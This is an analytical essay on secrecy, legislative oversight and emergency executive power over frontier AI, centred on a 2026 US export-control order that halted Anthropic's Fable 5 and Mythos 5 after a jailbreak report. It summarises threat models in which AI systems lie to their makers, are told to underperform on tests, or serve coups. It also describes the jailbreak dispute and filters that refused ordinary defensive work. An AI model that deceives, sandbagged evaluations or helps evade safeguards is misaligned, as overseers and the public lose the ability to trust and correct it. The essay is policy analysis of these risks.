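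The resulting group would have to decide, for instance, whether an AI should obey the company or the government if they disagreed, and whether to retrain a system at great cost because it might only be pretending to share its makers' goals. Kokotajlo wants the public to be able to follow these debates without terrorists getting the model's weights. He suggests that companies publish their internal test scores once their systems pass a certain level, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He admits that the same tiny group would still make the decisions.

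Staff at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, also worry about what happens inside companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI that can do AI research will help the leading company pull further ahead. The company may then release less to customers, and its power could grow undetected until it disrupts democratic institutions.

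Their remedy is very different from Kokotajlo's. They recommend "targeted transparency", in which companies tell selected staff and the relevant government agencies about their internal systems. They suggest that a government could offer access to energy and better security in exchange. This would make it harder for a company to hide its power from the state. It would also create more regulator-only knowledge and give both sides something to lose if the public objected to the bargain.

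Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the most extreme outcome, a coup. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey, but AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person. The danger is greatest if a few executives or officials have exclusive access to the best systems. Officials could demand such access on national security grounds, and company leaders could hide how capable their systems were, for example by instructing a model to do badly on tests.

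Forethought's argument goes well beyond Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which a principal regains control as soon as she learns the facts. If a small group already commanded an army of loyal machines, a legislature might learn everything and still be unable to act. The argument requires AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, which Forethought described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time. Forethought proposes, among other things, building up technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms would raise E.

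*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns similar fears into a fictional scenario meant as a forecast. A company called OpenBrain keeps its best AI for internal use and briefs the President. It tells Britain's AI testing institute nothing, because it promised to share models before "deployment" and defined that as external release. OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that the AI is working against the company, and Congress learns of this only when somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*.

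The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who help show that the AI has been lying. The committee later has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. When an opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI instead, the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and most voters accept this.

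Committee members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it difficult for any of them to plot against the rest but doesn't protect anyone outside the committee. The scenario leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power, but treats this as more likely if its members are divided, since one of them might then alert Congress or the press. A scenario can't show how likely any of this is, but the more hopeful ending depends heavily on luck, because neither Congress nor the public would have known about the problem without the leak.

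### Is the information really exclusive?

One objection is that legislatures often choose to be ignorant. Posner and Vermeule note that they hand the executive much of its discretion through "inaction and sheer passivity". Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests why this may be rational. A principal's benefit from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − αe, so it shrinks as she has more reason to trust the agent (α) and as the agent is more likely to be informed (e). With both at 0.9, the benefit is only 19% of what it would be if the agent were uninformed. When there are several principals, each may also leave the work to the others, because each receives only part of the benefit. Publishing a confidential report would achieve little if no legislator read it.

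The objection probably explains much of what happens in ordinary times. But legislators can't sensibly decide how much attention to pay to something they don't know exists. And even if most members are passive, that doesn't justify shutting out the few who want to look, as California's law may do with companies' summaries on internal use.

Another objection is that governments leak, as they did over the August framework and CAISSI's reporting line. Leaks make deep secrecy harder to maintain, but they are an unreliable substitute for disclosure. People who leak usually reveal a decision and some of the reasons for it, but seldom the evidence others would need to check it. Leaks also don't necessarily reach the people who ought to have the information. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If AI systems take over most of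 the work inside a project, as he and Forethought expect, fewer people will be in a position to leak.

Officials are never the only ones who know what is in a confidential report, because the company that wrote it also knows and can disclose it. Rival companies may also soon discover the capability the report describes. *AI 2027* assumes one dominant developer, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Such competition makes it hard for a small circle of executive officials to keep a capability secret for long.

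Whether a company will speak publicly depends on what it stands to gain. A developer has a strong reason to protest if a halt loses it customers, but less reason if the halted model was unreleased and the news would frighten investors. It may have no reason if the government is offering it a central place in a megaproject, with electricity, chips and protection from spies.

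## Has a government already acted on a private warning about an AI model?

The US government has acted on a private warning about an AI model at least once. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, about a day after Amazon's chief executive privately warned officials that users could get past the safeguards on one of them. The order was also private, but Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained the documents, so outsiders can compare the episode almost hour by hour with the sequence that critics fear.

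### From Amazon's call to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same system with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anybody could use Fable 5, which had filters to block requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected organisations, which were supposed to use it for defence.

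Officials were already nervous about who had this technology. Anthropic had shown them a list of 111 organisations that it planned to give an earlier Mythos model, then disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the company's access, but the administration had begun to threaten export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The Washington Post reported the details about the list. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

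Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something that its safeguards should prevent, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the jailbreak on a call scheduled for another purpose. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the company was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown.

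The warning came in a call from an investor, outside the official reporting channels, and it stopped the launch within a day. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and sources close to the company say that officials approved it. The tests before release had not led anyone to stop it.

On Friday morning Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and others. An official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls that the jailbreak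 was too narrow to justify this, but he failed to persuade the half-dozen officials on the line.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that they take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department doesn't publish them, and has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

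Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a general risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported. But he gave no evidence of this risk and did not mention the jailbreak as a reason, so Anthropic had to infer what had prompted the order.

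The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and had wanted to stop the release for Americans too. That is probably right, because they had spent the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model entirely. The letter was legally an export control, but in effect it was a development halt.

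Access returned more gradually. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 again for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

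### How dangerous was the flaw?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who previously led White House policy on AI, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June. By his account, a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when he refused, they reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks considered the jailbreak serious because it made a cyberweapon usable. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, since it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*).

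Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic listed could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

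Anthropic said this could happen because it had set the filters to block many harmless requests. The filters are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for signs of hacking. If they blocked only clearly dangerous requests, a small error could let one through. Anthropic therefore added a wide safety margin, so Fable also refused ordinary defensive work that looked somewhat like an attack. The company argued that Amazon's technique had got Fable to do work within this margin but had not unlocked the dangerous abilities the margin protected. A "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, would have been much more serious, and Anthropic said nobody had found one.

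The company had strong reasons to play down the flaw. It had recently been valued at $965 billion, had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and was competing with OpenAI to list first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that investors would also worry about a government that could switch off the company's products at will. Anthropic had also been fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

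But some outsiders who knew what was in Amazon's report agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. She got her copy from Anthropic, so she was not entirely neutral. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Most of them had presumably not read the report.

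Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon found. It published a comparison that others could try to repeat, while Sacks only described the danger. But the government has the stronger argument about what officials should have feared. The danger of a failed safeguard depends on what the model can do without it, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Officials could not know in an afternoon whether the same technique would soon produce something worse.

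Officials may also have known something that the public did not. Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, told him Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test, according to TechSpot, which cited The Economist. The story passed through several people, and such a test may give an attacker advantages that a criminal would lack. If it is roughly true, the alarm on 12 June was more reasonable than Amazon's findings alone would suggest. It would also be an example of information available only to regulators changing how officials interpreted a new warning.

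Sacks said that Anthropic refused to act, which a source close to the company denied. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, so a fix was possible, but the company could hardly have built one in 90 minutes. The filter also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why their failure in one case required a worldwide shutdown.

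### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The legal argument depends on what leaves a company when a customer uses its model. The customer types a question and the company's computers send back an answer, but the model's weights stay on those computers.

US export law applies to some transfers within the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Giving a foreign engineer the weights of Mythos would probably qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving a customer access to the running model would qualify. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. It also traditionally treated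 cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that access lets rivals copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the worry is plausible. But the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

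Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That would be a better reason to block those answers than to ban every foreigner from using the model, even for harmless requests like recipes, unless the filters were too weak to separate the dangerous from the harmless. The two sides disputed whether they were. Rozenshtein considers the overall legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

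The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order badly. One concerns military intelligence uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to citizens of every country, including close allies. Another allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

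On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left the judge little to cancel. An executive that can end an emergency order before a court rules on it may keep a legally doubtful power for later use.

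### What secrecy changed

Outsiders learned of the decision, the finding, the legal basis and the evidence at different times.

| What was at issue | Who had it on 12 June | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to restrict both models | Officials and Anthropic | The same evening, from Axios and Anthropic |
| The finding that a jailbreak existed | Amazon, officials and Anthropic | The same evening, in outline, from Anthropic |
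| The legal basis | Officials and Anthropic | On 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter |
| The evidence in Amazon's report | Amazon, officials and Anthropic | From descriptions by Anthropic and a few experts |

The order was therefore a shallow secret at most, and only for a few hours. Keeping Amazon's report from the public was easy to defend on 12 June, when nobody outside could be sure how useful the report would be to an attacker. Hiding the legal basis only delayed debate over whether the order was lawful, and that debate began in earnest as soon as Bloomberg published the letter.

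Legislators were told little more than the public. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which tests had led to the order, whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also offered to hear the answers in a classified session. If the executive branch was worried only about details leaking to hackers, it could have accepted this offer immediately.

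In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call", and said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done one, he pointed to CAISI. But the only public account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, and it favours the company.

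Nobody outside the talks can say with confidence what changed the government's mind. Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly, and a co-founder, Tom Brown, took over much of the negotiation from Amodei, which reportedly reduced friction. The security experts, the House members, foreign allies and Legion LegalTech were applying pressure in public. On the first night, an official had said the model should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The timing fits all of these explanations. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not clear what changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls.

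Other developers cannot learn from the case how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. After the order, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily somebody can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low for added ability. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could have argued on 12 June about how the technique scored instead of Amodei's attitude.

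The administration acted within a day, the company improved its safeguards, and customers got the models back in under three weeks. The administration can call this a success, and on that account, defenders of emergency action are right that officials can correct a mistaken order quickly. But customers who had done nothing wrong lost a product they depended on, and allied governments lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that European politicians warned about relying on American technology. Those concerns may outlast the order by years.

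### What if Anthropic had kept quiet?

If Anthropic had stayed silent, the order would still have become public soon, because customers would have noticed that Fable was gone and Axios learned of the letter the same evening. Silence would mainly have hidden the objections to the order. Sacks's account would have been almost the only one, Moussouris would not have received Amazon's report, and nobody would have published a comparison with weaker models. Even her involvement did not persuade the administration. Anthropic had brought in an outside expert, whom officials dismissed as a "radical Democrat". An expert chosen by both sides would have been harder to dismiss.

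Two weeks later, the White House acted less publicly, asking OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The news came from an unnamed source and an internal memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which The Information reported. OpenAI then announced the limited release itself.

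This was a request, so there was no licence requirement for a customer to challenge in court and no legal provision for scholars to examine. The public had never used GPT-5.6, so nobody would have missed it. If OpenAI had announced only a later launch date, people might have taken it for an ordinary delay. After what had happened to Anthropic, a request could be almost as effective as an order and much easier to hide. Kessler later said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process.

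Even Sacks seemed to think the administration was going too far. In late June he warned that the country would depart "at our peril" from a strategy of encouraging innovation (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

### A private briefing for the banks

In April the government had used a private warning in a much less drastic way. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of some of the largest US banks to a closed meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks understood the risk of AI-assisted attacks and were protecting their systems. Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

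The press learned of the meeting within days. By then Anthropic had published its basic finding that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and developers had repaired fewer than 1% of them, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) noted. Discussing particular flaws in public would have helped criminals more than depositors.

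Powell's presence also made the warning more believable, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, because he is somewhat independent. Some of Bloomberg's sources took his presence as a sign that officials were worried about the financial system and not just continuing their quarrel with Anthropic.

Of these cases, the meeting best supports the argument for discretion. Officials warned people who could reduce the danger and apparently gave no orders. But the meeting gave large banks an advantage, since the people Bloomberg named all ran institutions that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Smaller banks had to rely on Anthropic's announcement and the news. Three days later Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the limited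 release as its own precaution, so the public could not easily tell how much of the decision was the government's.

### Keeping models from British testers

In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers. The White House wanted to secure US systems before companies shared models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Officials also argued that the United States should test the models first because the companies were American.

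The companies reportedly did not object. Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic may have had its own reasons, because *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time within a month that it had declined to submit a model to the institute. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

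Testing American systems first is reasonable if a new model can break into them, but the request also removed a check on what American officials and companies said about their own models. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and British officials have no obvious interest in protecting the White House from embarrassment. If the two governments had disagreed about a model, someone outside the American executive would at least have known that the executive's conclusion was open to doubt.

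### A pause that customers could not see

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company made this decision, not the government.

OpenAI probably had little legal duty to tell American officials. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident would probably not cover a model that reached the internet without hurting anyone. The White House began to call incident reports compulsory only in October, after the pause had ended. Any report OpenAI made to Washington in September was therefore probably voluntary, and officials could not count on receiving one.

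The pause affected research, not products on sale, so customers saw no change. If a government had ordered OpenAI to stop the same work in a private letter, outsiders would have seen no difference.

### How much can so few cases show?

The June order shows that officials can go from a private warning to the worldwide withdrawal of a product in about a day, without a formal review by other departments and before any legislator has seen the evidence. We can infer much less from it about how often they will do this or be wrong. All of the government's interventions came from one administration within about six months, and most involved Anthropic, a company with which it was already fighting. Another government, or the same one dealing with a company it liked, might behave differently.

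These are also only the cases that came to light, so they can't show that secrets about AI never last. It is also hard to know whether publicity corrected the mistakes. Officials reversed both the June order and the request about British testers within about three weeks of the news breaking, but they might have done so anyway. Finding out would require comparing these two decisions with similar ones that stayed secret, which nobody outside the government and the companies can examine.

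## Why might speed and secrecy be right in a crisis?

In March 1788, Alexander Hamilton urged New Yorkers in *The Federalist 70* to accept a constitution with a single president. He thought one person would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any group could. He wrote that speed does more harm than good in a legislature, because disagreement makes members think harder and restrains the majority. He saw no such benefit in the executive, where rival leaders would keep obstructing a plan until it was finished, and in a war that obstruction could be disastrous.

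Hamilton also believed that a single leader was safer because the public would know whom to watch and blame, while a leader with a council can claim that his advisers overruled him. He thought a small council, of six to a dozen people, was worse than one ruler because its members could easily conspire. The executive circle that confronted Anthropic in June 2026 was about this size, and although Lutnick signed the order, outsiders have to guess who made the decision. Hamilton's argument therefore supports secrecy for a president who answers personally for the result much more than it does for a committee.

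### Do elections restrain presidents better than procedures?

Posner and Vermeule made the best-known modern version of the case in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which argued that governments should have wide latitude in an emergency. In an *Online Symposium* (2007) about the book, they explained that governments trade liberty against security all the time, and that in an emergency the executive is better placed than anyone else to judge the trade, so Congress and the courts should defer to it more than usual. Posner and Vermeule reject the common replies that only judges can stop a president from panicking and that emergency powers do lasting damage to liberty.

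*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* describes a dilemma for legislatures. Before a crisis, members lack the information to prepare for it and have little to gain from trying. Once it begins, they are too numerous and have too many procedures to manage it. Officials therefore act first, usually under old laws meant for something else, and then ask for new powers. Congress typically grants most, but not all, of what the executive requests. The June order fits the beginning of this pattern, since Lutnick relied on export rules written without a chatbot's customers in mind.

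Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that concern for re-election, popularity and credibility restrains presidents. They think politics and public opinion at least prevent "the most lurid forms of executive abuse", a line quoted in Law & Liberty's review. Posner later complained in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed* that readers had turned the book into a defence of unlimited power. He said he had meant that presidents and their agencies make most policy, and that he preferred action to gridlock.

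Posner and Vermeule say that Congress often knows too little to monitor the executive, but their colleague Huq (2012) objected in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* that the public knows even less. After critics focused on the prison at Guantánamo Bay, for example, officials moved detentions to Bagram in Afghanistan, where few people were looking. Huq also asked why a president would need to be believed if the law didn't matter. Posner and Vermeule answer that presidents need Congress to grant money and powers, which seems to concede that Congress's legal powers matter.

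Huq's objection is especially damaging to the case for secrecy. If elections are the main restraint on a president, voters need to know before they vote what the president has done. Posner and Vermeule's argument could justify keeping an order against an AI company secret for a few weeks, but not permanently.

Confidential AI reports also lack a visible event to confirm them. The crises Posner and Vermeule studied, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial collapse of 2008, began with events that everybody could see, and these convinced ordinary people that the experts' warnings were true. Officials acting on a company's private report about an unreleased model would be asking people for the same deference without such an event to persuade them.

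The authors also admit that the emergency in the broad sense "never ends", because technology has made the public permanently more vulnerable. The same may be true of AI, since each new model brings new dangers. If so, the argument for exceptional powers is much less attractive, because the powers would be permanent. Koh (2025) argued in *Concentration of Power in the Executive* that such concentration had made the United States more prone to "forever wars".

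### Harm that spreads faster than a debate

Some harm spreads too fast for a legislature to respond. In January 2003, a small malicious program called Slammer began copying itself across the internet. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Slammer reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. An AI system that broke into computers and copied itself might spread as quickly, and unlike Slammer it could change its methods when people tried to stop it. A government may also have to act before a deadline. A company can't recall a model's weights once it publishes them, so an order to prevent publication has to arrive first.

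But the need to act quickly doesn't last as long as many emergency orders do. After the 2001 attacks, the law authorising military force took seven days and the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, took 45. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Congress could not have voted before Lutnick sent his letter, but it had time to vote on whether the order should continue. Legislators can act quickly when they know about a danger and agree that it is urgent, so they will look slower than they are if officials keep the danger secret.

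Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, disputes that acting fast means having fewer rules. In *In Case of Emergency*, Holmes (2009) recalled when his daughter lay in a coma after a fall. Two nurses hurried in to prepare a transfusion, one holding a pouch of blood and the other his daughter's chart. They read the details aloud to each other, then swapped and read them again. Emergency staff follow protocols like this because frightened people in a hurry make mistakes, and the wrong blood can kill a patient. Holmes accepts that following a rule slavishly can hinder a response. But he thought that dismantling checks on its power had mainly given the Bush administration the freedom to "shoot first and aim afterward" (quoted by NYU Law).

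The literary scholar Elaine Scarry made a related argument in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). She argued that people can do their thinking before a crisis, and that those who say a crisis leaves no time to think forget this. A bystander trained in resuscitation, for example, doesn't have to work out what to do, because others have worked it out and the bystander has practised it. Scarry sees the constitutional rule that Congress must declare war in the same way, as a procedure that people settled on calmly for use in a crisis.

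The Slammer attack supports Holmes and Scarry more than it supports Hamilton. No president could have decided anything useful in ten minutes, and Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier. If an AI attack spread that fast, the only useful decisions would be those made in advance, such as giving an engineer standing authority to disconnect a model. If it took days, officials would have time for a checklist. On 12 June, officials could have given Anthropic the written evidence and asked an outside expert to try the same technique on a rival's model, which would have taken some hours.

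Posner and Vermeule would be right to stress that protocols are less reliable for unfamiliar dangers. Hospitals have given millions of transfusions, so the nurses knew exactly what to check. Nobody has that much experience with dangerous AI capabilities, and a rule written for one capability might not fit the next.

### Flaws that nobody has repaired

Secrecy can be useful even when there is no hurry, because attackers can use a published software flaw until someone repairs it. Security researchers therefore usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker. They also set a deadline for publishing it, because a company that expects no publicity may put off the repair. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days.

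AI makes this compromise harder to maintain. Mythos found thousands of flaws, and the volunteers who maintain free software can't work through that many in 90 days. That is a reason to keep the details secret for longer. But other companies' models will soon find many of the same flaws, so keeping the details secret for a long time may not protect anyone.

Officials may also have their own reasons to keep a flaw secret. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it told the company. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in England. If the NSA had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer computers would have been exposed. The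 agency now has a role in the federal review of frontier models, so it could again have to choose between getting flaws fixed and using them.

### Will people report mistakes without protection?

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

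The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before anyone else sees a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots unless they concern an accident or a crime, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in about two million reports.

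Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, want AI companies to report their problems too, and cite aviation as an industry where this is well established. They expect companies to worry about trade secrets, their reputations, lawsuits and rivals who keep quiet. A company might avoid rigorous safety tests if it had to disclose the results. They propose that only governments should see how a company trains its models, that reports to others should sometimes be anonymous, and that companies should be legally protected from liability for what they report. Some of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from this protection, but the FAA's experience suggests that the problem is real.

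But neither arrangement is a good precedent for sharing information only with regulators. NASA publishes mistakes in a public database without revealing who made them. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities and near misses with independent experts and other participating developers. United's warning was little use to the passengers on the TWA flight because it stayed inside one airline, and a warning that only a few officials see could fail in the same way.

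Anonymity will be harder to arrange for AI companies than for pilots because there are only a few frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers could identify one from its tests. Companies may therefore need a delay before others see their reports. They also have less claim to leniency where the law already requires them to report, as it does in California, although no law can easily make a company search thoroughly for something it would prefer not to find.

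### Are people franker in private?

Posner and Vermeule warn that officials who deliberate in public may posture, commit themselves too early and hold back proposals that could later embarrass them. Some of the best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. Its staff recorded the meetings to help write the minutes, but most members didn't know that the staff also kept typed transcripts. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years. Economists could then compare how members spoke before and after they knew their words would be published.

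In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), the economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used the transcripts to record whether each member had spoken against the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Members were less likely to do so after 1993. Official votes would have been a poor guide to disagreement, because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. Meade had earlier found a disagreement rate of roughly 30% in the discussions but only about 7.5% in the votes.

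In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied what members talked about in the 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired. They used an algorithm to group words that tended to appear together into topics. They then compared newer members with experienced ones, expecting the newer members to react more strongly to publicity because they had more of a reputation to build. They subtracted the change in the experienced members' behaviour after 1993 from the change in the newer members' behaviour, which removes anything that affected both groups equally.

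They found that publicity had both good and bad effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures, as if they had prepared better. When it moved on to interest rates, they said less, asked fewer questions and stayed closer to Greenspan's topics. The economists also measured each member's influence by checking whether colleagues later took up the topics that member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

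Neither study shows whether the committee set better interest rates as a result. The committee also had 19 participants who met about eight times a year to discuss a familiar problem. A few officials facing an unfamiliar AI model would have less time to prepare, so they might lose the frankness without gaining much in return. But the studies show that people behave differently even when publication is five years away. Posner and Vermeule similarly argue that officials who expect later disclosure are more disciplined now. Officials deciding about AI could therefore meet in private and still know that their reasons would later be made public.

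### The missile crisis and the Iraqi weapons

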